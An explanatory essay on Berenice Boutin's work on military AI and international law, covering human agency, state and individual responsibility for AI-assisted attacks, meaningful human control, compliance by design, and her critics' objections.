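# Berenice Boutin on human agency in military AI and international law

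## Boutin's position and the law behind it

Berenice Boutin is a senior researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague. She studies what happens to the law of war when armed forces delegate tasks to artificial intelligence, such as sorting drone footage, flagging possible targets or, in some weapons, opening fire. From 2020 to 2024 she led DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence), a project that brought together lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists.

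Boutin holds that international law is built around human beings, acting alone or through states. Its rules on fighting presuppose that a person will look at the facts, weigh them and decide, and its rules on responsibility presuppose that a person's act or omission lies behind each violation. She therefore argues that AI should help people in war to decide, but should not take over decisions that the law leaves to them. In its opening announcement, *DILEMA research project on military AI formally started*, the Asser Institute framed the project's aim as a question of how to ensure that military AI will "support but never replace" the critical judgement of soldiers.

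Boutin does not oppose military AI. The project looked for conditions under which armed forces could benefit from the technology while staying within the law, according to the Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Boutin (2021) recommended that states start by enforcing existing law rather than by seeking a ban, and only then consider a new treaty.

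The argument has three premises:

1. Responsibility in international law rests on human conduct.
2. Some military decisions require human judgement.
3. AI can weaken both the conduct and the judgement while a human remains formally in charge.

Boutin doubts that requiring a human to approve every strike would remove the danger, because a person can be formally in charge without really making the decision. In *Killer algorithms*, a 2022 University of Amsterdam interview, she describes a machine that suggests a decision within five seconds on the basis of a million data points. She says no human has the mental capacity to second-guess that suggestion, so the machine in effect makes a decision that nobody has officially assigned to it.

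Boutin's premises about conduct and judgement are independent, so evidence for one does not support the other. A lawyer could agree that responsibility always needs a human act and still think that deciding to switch a system on is enough. Another could be satisfied with how the law assigns blame and still insist that a person, not a program, must decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

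### From peacekeepers to algorithms

Before turning to AI, Boutin studied how responsibility is allocated in joint military operations. This was the subject of her doctorate, which she completed at the University of Amsterdam in 2015, according to the Asser Institute's profile page, *Dr Berenice Boutin*. In such operations, a soldier from one state's forces may take orders from another state's general or from the United Nations. If the soldier breaks the law, the question is which state or organisation is responsible.

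The Dutch courts faced this problem over Srebrenica. In September 2013 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the state responsible for deaths that followed when Dutch peacekeepers sent men out of their compound in 1995, even though the peacekeepers were serving under the United Nations. Boutin wrote about the litigation in 2012 and again after the judgment. The outcome depended largely on "effective control", meaning who actually directed the conduct in question, and in 2017 she published a causal analysis of that test. Control and causation are also central to her later work on AI. The peacekeeping cases required courts to decide which of several organisations had control. When a computer system is fast and opaque, the person at the screen may have very little control, and lawyers have to find the relevant human decision somewhere else.

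Boutin turned to technology in 2018, when she wrote a position paper on AI and international law with Haye Hazenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven. That year she also began a two-year project, funded by the Gerda Henkel Foundation, on what increasingly autonomous military technologies mean for state responsibility. She then received a grant from the Dutch Research Council, for which she had applied with Terry Gill and Tom van Engers of the University of Amsterdam. The university announced it under the title "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies". The DILEMA project kept both concepts. It uses "human agency" to mean the human capacity to perceive, deliberate, set goals and decide. Compliance by design means building legal obligations into a system's requirements from the start of development.

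DILEMA ran from September 2020 to December 2024 and split its main question into three: why human involvement is essential, where it matters most, and how engineers can ensure it. Its partners included the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the arms manufacturer Thales Nederland, NATO's legal office and the peace organisation PAX. Boutin co-supervised the doctoral research of two team members, Taylor Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska, who have since developed their own arguments.

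The project's final product is *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an open-access book that Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh edited. Its thirteen chapters range from cyber operations and large language models to enhanced soldiers and the translation of humanitarian law into code, and the first presents the DILEMA project itself. Some of the chapters are hard to reconcile with Boutin's premises. Bächle (2026), in *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier*, argues that responsibility, control and accountability are reassuring words that often don't match how people and machines interact. If that is right, it is a problem for any position that relies on locating a responsible human. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026), another chapter, is closer to her concern with design and review. It proposes that armed forces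 study each failure after deployment and use the findings in later decisions, so that an accident nobody could have foreseen does not happen again.

### What the law requires before an attack

International humanitarian law governs how parties conduct an armed conflict, whatever their reasons for going to war. Three of its rules dominate the debate on military AI. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully, and states that are not party to it, including the United States, accept the core of these rules as customary law.

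A commander might believe the enemy keeps ammunition in a warehouse at the edge of a town, next to a row of houses.

Under the principle of *distinction*, the commander must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property, and attack only the military targets. The warehouse is a lawful target if it holds ammunition, but the houses and the people in them are not. It can be hard to tell which people may be attacked, because civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a man carrying a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer.

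*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. The commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The treaty gives no numerical threshold or formula for weighing the two. Because the rule concerns expectations, a strike may have been lawful even if it kills more people than anyone could reasonably have foreseen, and may have been unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody.

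*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps for applying the other two rules. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the warehouse is a military target, choose weapons and timing to spare civilians (a smaller bomb, or an hour when the street is empty), give an effective warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes clear the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The treaty addresses much of this to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". People who think the law presupposes human decision-makers can point to that phrase, but it doesn't settle how much of the work behind the decision a person may leave to a machine.

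In the interview, Boutin rejects the idea of a legal vacuum around AI, because the established norms already apply whatever technology an army uses. She worries, though, that designers may never have had these norms in mind. She gives the example of an image-recognition system that a private company builds for a civilian purpose and an army later adopts. Nobody at the company had any reason to think about the difference between civilians and combatants, but the system may now help the army tell them apart.

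### Who answers for a violation

When an attack breaks these rules, international law provides separate ways to hold the state and individual people responsible.

State responsibility follows the articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it. Attribution means treating what people do as the state's own conduct. This is normally simple for soldiers, since armed forces are organs of the state and their official acts count as its own. Responsibility generally does not require proof that a soldier meant to break the law or that any damage occurred. A responsible state must stop the violation, offer suitable guarantees against repetition and make good the harm. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of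 artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) argues that these rules still work well when software comes between the soldier and the outcome, provided that lawyers look beyond the operator to the people who chose and deployed the system.

Individual criminal responsibility, which can lead to a prison sentence, is narrower. A prosecutor has to show that the accused committed the act with the required state of mind, which usually means intending the consequences or being aware that they would follow. Boutin, who drafted this part of her 2021 paper with Klonowska's assistance, sees a serious difficulty here. Suppose a soldier follows a system's recommendation with no real means of checking it, and the strike hits a bus full of civilians. It is hard to say that the soldier intended to kill civilians or knew it would happen. Some lawyers reply that recklessness could be enough, as the international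 tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted for certain crimes. On that view, a person who foresees a risk to civilians and accepts it can be guilty.

A commander is liable for the crimes of subordinates if he or she had effective control over them, knew of their acts and failed to prevent or punish them. The paper suggests that this liability could extend to a commander who knowingly fields an unpredictable weapon. It is much more cautious about holding developers criminally liable. A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to violate the law is an easy case, but most failures will come from a mixture of design choices, human error and circumstances at the time, and prosecuting a distant programmer for those would probably be scapegoating. Boutin thinks civil liability under national law suits developers better.

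Individual criminal responsibility and state responsibility are separate. A prosecution can fail for lack of intent while the state remains fully responsible for the same strike. Boutin can therefore say that there may be a responsibility gap for individuals while denying that there is one for states.

### Two kinds of system

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Boutin's example is an air-defence system in automatic mode, which identifies incoming threats and fires at them within limits people set in advance. An operator may be able to abort, but has little time and limited information about the situation.

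A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but a human formally decides. In the interview, Boutin describes software that scans images of hundreds of kilometres of terrain, combines them with other data such as phone metadata, and flags a particular spot as a terrorist camp. The software cannot launch a strike itself, so an officer reads the result and decides whether to order one.

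Boutin writes that in practice there is "a very fine line between algorithmic decision-support and algorithmic ...", although a person picks the particular target only in the first case. One reason the line is so fine is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without properly assessing it. Another is that data an army gathers for surveillance may end up in a targeting file months later, so nobody can reliably sort systems into lethal and harmless ones by their original purpose.

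This is why she told her interviewer that there were no "killer robots" in use but that there were already "killer algorithms". By "killer robots" she presumably meant machines that hunt people, because an air-defence system in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the standard definition, and armies have had those for years. Later work supports her claim about algorithms. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe AI as already part of the daily reality of armed conflict, in targeting and decision support as well as in logistics and intelligence.

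### Where the argument is written down

Boutin has not set out the whole position in any one text. It is spread across five, which differ in kind and in who signed them.

Boutin is the sole author of two of these works: the 2021 briefing paper, which a Dutch government advisory committee on international law commissioned, and the article on state responsibility, which appeared online in November 2022 and in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* in 2023. The interview also gives her own words, but it is short and informal. It is probably older than the university's page suggests, because the Asser Institute's *Killer Algorithms* (2021) reproduces the same conversation, dated 14 June 2021.

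The other two are joint work. In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a book chapter first posted in May 2022, Boutin and Woodcock (2024) try to make the demand that humans keep meaningful control over weapons specific enough to use. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* is dated January 2023 and went online on 8 February. It has six authors: Boutin, Klonowska, Magdalena Pacholska, Sadjad Soltanzadeh, Woodcock and Tomasz Zurek. They work in law, philosophy and computer science, and they don't agree on everything. Pacholska, for example, argues in a separate article that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, whereas Boutin thinks it requires lawyers to ask what counts as human conduct in the first place.

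Authorship matters because Boutin's sole-authored work supports the three premises unevenly. She argues at length that responsibility rests on human conduct and that AI can reduce the operator's role to a nominal one, but she gives far less support to the premise about judgement. In the article she grants that proportionality and distinction "may not be reducible to code", and concludes that if a system cannot comply with such a principle, the state must either stop developing it or redesign it so that humans are sufficiently involved. This leaves open whether AI systems can comply.

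The Asser Institute's six-author Statement says flatly that machines should not be given decisions which "for legal or moral reasons, necessarily require human engagement and judgement". It does not list those decisions. It comes closest when it discusses the targeting of people, where it calls for humans to define precise criteria, in line with international law, for who may be a target. A machine could still apply such criteria, so the Statement does not go as far as saying that a human must make the final identification.

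## Human conduct as a condition of state responsibility

Boutin argues most fully for the first premise, that responsibility rests on human conduct, in her article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*. The article begins with the undisputed point that a state can act only through people. They fire the missiles and sign the orders, and the law treats some of what they do as acts of the state.

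Under the articles of the International Law Commission (2001), a wrongful act must consist of conduct, meaning an action or an omission. Boutin notes that the articles and their official commentary describe those who act as human beings, persons, individuals and agents. They also mention corporations, entities and groups, but those consist of people too. She concludes that human conduct is a precondition for state responsibility, so no state is responsible for harm that does not result from something a person did or failed to do.

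Boutin adds, more tentatively, that it "can be argued" that attribution also relies on a causal link, so that the person's act or omission must have caused the breach or contributed to it. If an operator formally supervises a system that works too fast for anyone to follow, and has no meaningful way of changing what it does, a lawyer could argue that the operator contributed no conduct at all. The lawyer would then have to look for people whose choices did make a difference, such as, in Boutin's example, those who decided to deploy a system without verifying that it was reliable.

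### The four scenarios

Boutin works through four systems, from an ordinary tool to a machine that does not exist.

In the simplest case, object-recognition software helps a soldier who can also see the scene directly. The soldier stays in control, so their actions contribute directly to the outcome. If the soldier breaks the law, the state is responsible under Article 4, the rule on state organs.

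Boutin considers the operator's power to abort an attack meaningless when an air-defence system is in automatic mode. She relies instead on the earlier decisions to deploy the system, switch it on and set the limits within which it may attack. The people who make those decisions, whether officers or politicians, act as state organs, so Article 4 applies again.

When software suggests targets, attribution rests on the operator's conduct if the operator weighs each suggestion against what he or she knows of the situation. If the operator's control is only superficial, Boutin thinks it sounder to rely on the conduct of the officials who adopted the system, because they could ask about its capabilities and risks and decide where to use it and under how much human control. Article 4 applies in both cases, so in principle a court could hold the state responsible without choosing between them.

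Boutin considers a hypothetical AI so independent, perhaps even sentient, that it behaves beyond human control. She takes no position on whether anyone should build it. She writes that the link between such a system and any human conduct could be "too vague and weak" to support attribution to a state. A lawyer might still attribute the AI's behavior to the state by treating the AI itself as an agent of the state under Article 8, which covers those who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

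Boutin finds this solution problematic. It would make anything the AI did on the state's behalf attributable to the state, but only by treating the AI as an independent agent with a degree of subjectivity. That would indirectly support the idea that AI systems can have moral agency or legal personality, which she considers highly debatable. Amid debate about how to keep human agency over AI, she would rather preserve the role of humans in the law of responsibility as well. The wording of Article 8 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is another obstacle. It covers "a person or group of persons", so software would first have to count as a person.

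Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, but she leaves unclear how the independent AI's conduct would be attributed to a state, since she doubts the usual basis of attribution and advises against the alternative. Perhaps she means that states should never field such a system, though she doesn't say so.

### Is attribution automatic?

Boutin accepts that a state can be responsible without any intent or fault on the soldier's part, but she argues that there must be a human act or omission. Rebecca Crootof and Robin Geiß, who have both written on state responsibility for autonomous weapons, regard attribution as straightforward because everything soldiers do in their official capacity counts as conduct of the state, whether they use a rifle or an algorithm. Boutin replies that they assume there is conduct to attribute, which is the point in doubt, since the rule covers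 only the conduct of state organs.

Boutin is right as a matter of logic, but it is hard to think of a realistic attack without human conduct. An officer who approves a strike that software recommended has still ordered a strike. A gunner who fires at coordinates from headquarters may not know what is there, but nobody doubts that firing the gun is conduct. The officer does lose influence over the outcome to the software. That loss affects attribution only if attribution requires a causal link, so Boutin's reply to Crootof and Geiß depends on that requirement, which is the most tentative step in her argument.

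### Does the law require a causal link?

Boutin supports the earlier steps with the Commission's commentary but cites no authority for the causal link. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, argues that the authorities support the opposite view. She notes that the commentary bases attribution on legal criteria and "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Roberto Ago, who gave the articles their basic structure as the Commission's special rapporteur, had written that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality".

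The commentary alone might be compatible with Boutin's argument, since a causal link that is not enough for attribution could still be necessary. Ago's statement is much harder to reconcile with it. Fleming (2022), in *Causation, Fault and Function in the Rules of Attribution*, also argues that attribution is not primarily causal, and Gaeta draws on that chapter to describe the basis of attribution as functional. An act belongs to the state because the person was performing one of the state's functions. A soldier's attack is therefore the state's attack, even if a software fault determined where the missile landed. Humanitarian law supports this conclusion, since Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

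Gaeta also finds the four scenarios inconsistent. For air defence and target recommendations, Boutin traces the breach to the decision to use the system. But someone would also have decided to use the independent AI, so it is unclear why the link should fail there. If a decision to use a system is always enough to establish causation, the causal test excludes nothing and lawyers can drop it. Boutin could answer that people set the limits within which an air-defence system fires, whereas the hypothetical AI would evolve beyond any limits they set. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree, and she gives no threshold.

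Gaeta is less accurate when she presents the Article 8 route as Boutin's solution, since Boutin calls it problematic. But she catches a technical mistake in Boutin's discussion of it. Boutin suggests that Article 7, which covers organs and agents that exceed their authority, might help with the independent AI, but according to Gaeta, that rule doesn't extend to those whose conduct falls under Article 8.

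Rohit Gupta makes a similar criticism in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), calling the reliance on causality a "fundamental error". Gupta also says that Boutin absolves the state in the last scenario, which overstates her text. Gupta thinks the attribution rules apply only to the people who deploy a fully autonomous system, not to the system itself, and would add a duty on states to prevent the harm such a system might do. The state would then be responsible for its own lack of care. Gupta admits that a state could plead that it had made its best efforts, or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do.

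In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, published a month after Boutin's article, her colleague Magdalena Pacholska (2022) rejects the causal link. She holds that a commander's wrongful decision to use a fully autonomous weapon is enough to make the state responsible. Yet she is willing to take the step that Boutin resists. A commander might field a complex weapon that has passed its legal review, in conditions just like those of its tests, and it might still malfunction. If the state's responsibility depends on that commander's wrongdoing, the commander would have to face military justice, which seems unfair to Pacholska.

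Boutin therefore suggests that the law could develop to treat the weapon as an agent of the state, but only for state responsibility and without implying that it has moral agency. The law may not need this change, because a state can be responsible for an attack even if the commander is not guilty of a crime.

Under current law, the critics have the stronger argument about causation. Causation can still matter when a court decides whether a state broke a rule that concerns a particular result. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, imagines a state that sends an AI-enabled drone into another country to kill a terrorist, but the drone kills a civilian instead because its facial recognition is faulty. He asks whether the ban on using force requires causation, but he treats this as a question about the content of the ban, not about attribution.

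Gaeta worries that a state could blame an unlawful attack on software that nobody can explain, and deny that the attack was its own act. Armed forces already disclose little about their operations. If victims had to trace an attack to a particular decision about procurement or deployment, the state they were accusing would hold most of the evidence. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in cyber operations, where learning systems can produce outcomes that are hard to trace to a specific human.

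Boutin's effort to identify which human decision led to a violation is still useful after the conduct has been attributed to a state. A responsible state may have to offer guarantees of non-repetition, and it can hardly offer them without knowing whether the fault lay in the testing, the settings or the order to deploy.

### Gaps that attribution cannot close

Even when an attack is attributable to a state, the state may not have broken any rule. Pacholska defends the view that an attack on civilians doesn't violate the principle of distinction if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake of fact. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

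Gaeta disagrees and holds that even a reasonable mistake can violate the ban on attacking civilians. If Pacholska is right, there is a gap, but AI did not create it, because it also exists when a human sentry misidentifies a target. Boutin does not examine the content of these rules in detail, so when she denies that there is a gap, she means a gap in attribution. She suggests that states discuss strict liability, under which they could be responsible even if they had taken care, but this would require new rules.

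Her conclusion is also easiest to accept for a state's own forces. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) discusses the harder question of when a state is responsible for violations its own organs did not commit. The standard that the International Court of Justice applied in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment requires a claimant to show that the state directed or enforced the violations. Opaque systems and weak human control make that extremely difficult to prove. The article favors the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, under which overall control is enough.

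Between allied states, responsibility depends on knowledge. In one of Boutin's examples, a state supplies a partner with AI-generated target suggestions, and the partner attacks without adequate human approval. The supplier can also be responsible if it becomes aware of this, for instance because the same targeting mistakes keep happening.

### Why criminal cases are harder

SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats state and criminal responsibility as complementary ways of preventing an accountability gap. The two differ most in how they treat the state of mind of the people involved.

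Suppose a soldier launches an autonomous weapon at a column of tanks and a software failure sends it into a school. According to Gaeta, the soldier has performed the physical part of the crime, which is directing an attack. The attack is still the soldier's act, even though the failure explains why it hit a school. This doesn't settle whether the soldier had the required intent, but a soldier who knew that the weapon had made such errors before might have had it.

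This question is especially important under the Statute of the International Criminal Court. Gaeta reads the Statute as allowing the court to prosecute an attack that was not intended to hit civilians only if it was disproportionate and took place in an international conflict. In the view of Marta Bo, whom Gaeta follows on this point, most indiscriminate attacks will go unpunished unless the intent requirement for the crime of attacking civilians includes at least the most serious forms of risk-taking. In a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Bo disputes that there will always be accountability gaps for mistakes in war, with or without AI.

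Boutin's method of looking higher up the chain of command for a responsible human works less well here. It makes it easier to find someone whose decision mattered, but usually harder to show that this person intended or foresaw a particular attack on civilians. A minister who approved a targeting system two years earlier may have known nothing about the town where it failed. However, Boutin raises the possibility in a 2021 paper that commanders could be responsible if they neglect to find out how a system performs and what its use leads to.

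Besides the risk of scapegoating, holding developers liable faces another obstacle. A war crime must take place during an armed conflict and be connected with it, but programmers usually work in peacetime and not for any specific war. Gaeta sees one possible solution, which she says scholars have yet to explore. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and lawyers might read it as also binding the individuals who develop the weapon. Bo is more willing to hold programmers liable. She argues that they partly decide how a weapon will behave after activation, so they could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime.

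### A human somewhere

If Boutin's first premise is correct, state responsibility requires human involvement at some point before an attack, but not a human judgement about each attack. She considers a state responsible for an air-defence system that identifies and attacks targets by itself, because people switched it on and set its limits. The same reasoning would cover a weapon that searches for vehicles or even people, as long as officials chose to field it and defined its task. In her 2021 paper, Boutin even suggests that some critical human decisions might move to the stages of conception, testing, acquisition and deployment.

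If attribution also required a close causal link between an official's decision and the result, that would count against fielding any weapon too independent to have such a link, because its victims might have no state to hold responsible. But this requirement has the least legal support of any part of the argument, and without it a commander's order to deploy is enough for attribution. The case for having a person decide on each target then has to rest on the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, or on ethics.

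## Human control and human agency in the debate on autonomous weapons

Diplomats and campaigners who want humans to decide on targets usually call for "meaningful human control", which means that a human has sufficient and informed control over a weapon or an attack. Boutin shares their concern, but she thinks the debate has focused too much on the operator in the moments before a strike.

### Control over what?

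The phrase "meaningful human control" seems to come from a 2013 policy paper on British unmanned systems by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), points out that the group first asked the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks, then used the same phrase to distinguish the weapons that nobody should develop. By May 2014 the phrase was a standard term in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.

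In their 2016 paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 derive the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. According to the paper, control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the purpose, the system and the surroundings. Someone must also be able to intervene in time, and someone must answer for the result.

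Supporters of human control over autonomous weapons disagree about what humans should control. The NGO Article 36 says they should control each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross says they should control the weapon's critical functions, meaning selecting and engaging targets. Some states want human control at every stage from design onwards.

Suppose a drone circles for six hours over a wide area and strikes any radar station it detects. If control over the weapon is enough, a commander who understands the drone and can recall it has control. If control must extend to the critical functions, a person must take part in choosing the radar stations. If it must extend to each attack, whether the commander has control depends on whether the six hours count as one attack or several.

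Roff and Moyes defend human control over attacks. The First Additional Protocol refers to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and Roff and Moyes infer from this that humans must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level. A general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough. They admit that the law doesn't define how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. They fear that armies will stretch the term "attack" until one approval covers targets scattered across a region, and they want the requirement of human control to prevent this.

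The United States objects that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", because a computer may perform some functions better than a person. Zamani objects on more technical grounds to the elements of control that the UN Secretary-General compiled from states' submissions in 2024. These elements include the ability to interrupt or deactivate a system, but some munitions select a target after launch and nobody can recall them, even though it is fairly easy to establish who launched them.

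Others defend the concept's openness. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) assign three functions to human control: preventing breaches of the law, securing accountability, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, they also argue that the concept means negotiators don't have to draw an exact line between automation and autonomy. Negotiators can ask what kind of control humans should have over any weapon, which seems easier to negotiate.

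### Boutin's criticisms

In her 2021 briefing paper, Boutin finds "limited substantive agreement beyond the term itself" on meaningful human control. It is unclear, for instance, whether an operator who can only approve a target or abort an attack has meaningful control. She doubts that either power is much use when the software works too fast for anyone to check.

She also thinks the focus on selecting and engaging targets hides other human decisions, such as earlier choices by designers and officials that affect whether anyone can use the weapon lawfully. She draws on the theory of technological mediation, which holds that tools shape how people perceive the world and decide what to do in it. If software shows an officer ten suspicious buildings, the officer may choose freely among them, but the software has determined which ten to show. It would be too simple to say that either the officer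 or the machine is in control.

Boutin and Woodcock keep the concept in their chapter, *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*. They try to refine it by asking what it is for and how it relates to agency and responsibility, and they extend it beyond autonomous weapons. The Asser Institute's later DILEMA Statement, which has six authors, credits meaningful human control with helping to frame the early debate, but considers human agency the better tool for analysing how people and AI systems influence each other.

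The complaint about vagueness is fair, and the concept's supporters largely concede it. The complaint about the operator is less fair to Roff and Moyes, who had already described human control as beginning with design, acquisition and training and continuing through to accountability after the fighting. Their disagreement with Boutin is narrower and concerns when critical decisions are made. They want good design so that a commander can judge each attack, whereas she suggests that some of the critical decisions might be made earlier.

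### What agency adds

The DILEMA project uses "agency" to cover more than the final decision, which makes the concept most useful for decision-support systems. An officer who can reject every recommendation has complete control over whether a missile is launched, but may have had no part in setting the system's goals, may see only what it displays, and may have no time to deliberate. A test based only on who can stop the attack would miss these limits on the officer's agency.

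The concept also covers people far from the battlefield. The Statement describes design and regulation as ways humans exercise agency before anyone deploys a system.

Human agency is no more precise a term than human control. Perceiving, deliberating and setting goals all come in degrees, and the Statement sets no minimum for any of them. Writers on the subject also use the term in different ways. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act, and describes "distributed agency" between humans and machines. Boutin could accept that as a description of how people work with software, but as a legal concept it would be hard to reconcile with her reluctance to treat AI as an agent. Agency is probably more useful for diagnosing a problem than for drafting a rule. A treaty would still need concrete requirements,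 such as a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation or a display of the evidence against it.

### Compliance by design

Boutin's practical proposal, compliance by design, adapts value-sensitive design to legal obligations. Value-sensitive design is a method from the ethics of technology in which engineers identify ethical values and build them into a product from the start. Boutin assigns tasks to three stages.

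During development, engineers should make the system explainable, reduce automation bias and design its interaction with users to support their thinking. The Statement adds that the choice of goals, parameters and training data should follow the law, and that companies should involve legal advisers and future users.

A state buying a system from a company or another state should test during procurement whether the system meets these criteria. Boutin wants robust testing and certification that also assess how well people can work with the system.

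During deployment, the main duty falls on commanders, and Boutin expects much less of operators. Commanders can ask for the technical specifications, assess the system's reliability before they use it, and arrange for continued monitoring.

Boutin derives states' duties from existing law. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. She takes this to imply that states must design and train algorithms in line with humanitarian law and refrain from developing or adopting technology that cannot comply with it. Since state responsibility does not require damage, a state could violate this duty before its system has harmed anyone. Human rights law also requires states to make private companies within their jurisdiction respect human rights, through legislation if necessary.

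This is an interpretation of a very general duty. Common Article 1 dates from 1949 and does not mention design. But it would be odd to read it as letting a state knowingly build a system its soldiers could not use lawfully, even though the state might answer that it ensures respect by training its soldiers and punishing offenders.

Boutin's argument has a firmer legal basis in the duty to review new weapons under Article 36, at least for states that have joined the First Additional Protocol. The article doesn't prescribe how they should carry out a review. The Asser Institute's Statement recommends that AI applications used in targeting "become subject to" such reviews, which suggests its authors did not assume that they already were. Software that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, and Klonowska has written a separate article on the question. The Statement also recommends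 repeated checks during deployment, because a single review may reveal little about how a system will behave later.

Compliance by design does not require engineers to turn every rule into code. Boutin accepts in her article on state responsibility that a state can redesign a system that fails to comply so that humans are more involved, instead of halting its development. If software cannot apply a rule, the right design may be a system that stops and waits for a person.

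In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that states may leave too much of this work to industry. They found that references to humanitarian law were largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. Yet suppliers make legally important choices, such as how certain a system must be before it classifies something as a target. Bruun and Goussac also argue that design alone cannot guarantee compliance, which also depends on how and in what circumstances a system is used. A well-designed system can contribute to a violation if soldiers use it in a setting it was not designed for.

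Boutin's scheme can accommodate most of this, because she places the legal duties on states and gives commanders a continuing role. But it means a state cannot rely on a supplier's certificate. Bruun and Goussac say states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims.

### Deciding before the facts are known

The hardest part of Boutin's argument to defend is her suggestion that elements of critical human decision-making "might be relocated" to earlier stages. A designer who decides that a weapon may attack ammunition stores can't know that three years later a bus full of refugees will break down beside one.

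Human Rights Watch (2021), in a briefing paper with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that proportionality requires decisions in context at the moment of attack, and that nobody can program a machine in advance for an infinite number of scenarios. Even if better software weakened the point about programming, the designer would still not know the later facts. The duty to call off an unlawful attack also continues after the attack has begun. Boutin's paper supports the objection, because the distance from the battlefield that makes her reluctant to hold programmers criminally liable is also a reason not to let them decide about attacks.

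Boutin could best reply that an early decision can limit which questions arise later. She proposes moving only parts of the decision to earlier stages, and deployment is one of those stages. Designers could restrict a system to certain kinds of target, and a commander who knows the area could then limit where and for how long it operates. A naval air-defence system that fires only at incoming missiles, over open sea, for one hour, leaves few facts about civilians to discover at the last moment. If a planned use leaves such facts open, her conclusion about redesign applies, and the state has to put a person back into the process or give up that use.

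Operators often don't exercise judgement, and Boutin could cite this in support of her suggestion to rely on them less. But the support is limited, because being unable to judge an attack properly while it is happening doesn't mean that someone judged it properly a year earlier. It may mean that the weapon should not be used in that situation.

The reply works well for narrow tasks in predictable surroundings, but badly for a weapon that searches a town for several days. It also brings Boutin closer to Roff and Moyes than her criticism of human control suggests. This is because both positions would then require a human judgement near the attack whenever its lawfulness depends on facts that emerge only then.

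### If machines followed the law better than soldiers

Boutin's argument for human involvement at this stage rests on compliance with the law. If a system could apply the law reliably by itself, the duty to redesign it would no longer require a human. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons on grounds that would still hold in that case. The two Israeli law professors accept for the sake of argument that such weapons may be more precise than soldiers and follow the rules more closely.

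Shany and Shereshevsky start from the fact that humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, but he didn't, partly because the man no longer looked to him like a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon would systematically use all the force the law allows, whereas a human may always decide not to. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as part of human dignity and of the law's humanitarian purpose.

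One objection is that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, so removing them might save more lives than their mercy does. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they are defending the capacity to choose, whatever the motive and whether or not it reduces suffering. Their position is consistent, but it could mean accepting more deaths to preserve a choice that soldiers may seldom make. The argument is also weaker for long-range weapons, because an artillery crew firing at coordinates would never have seen the man Orwell spared.

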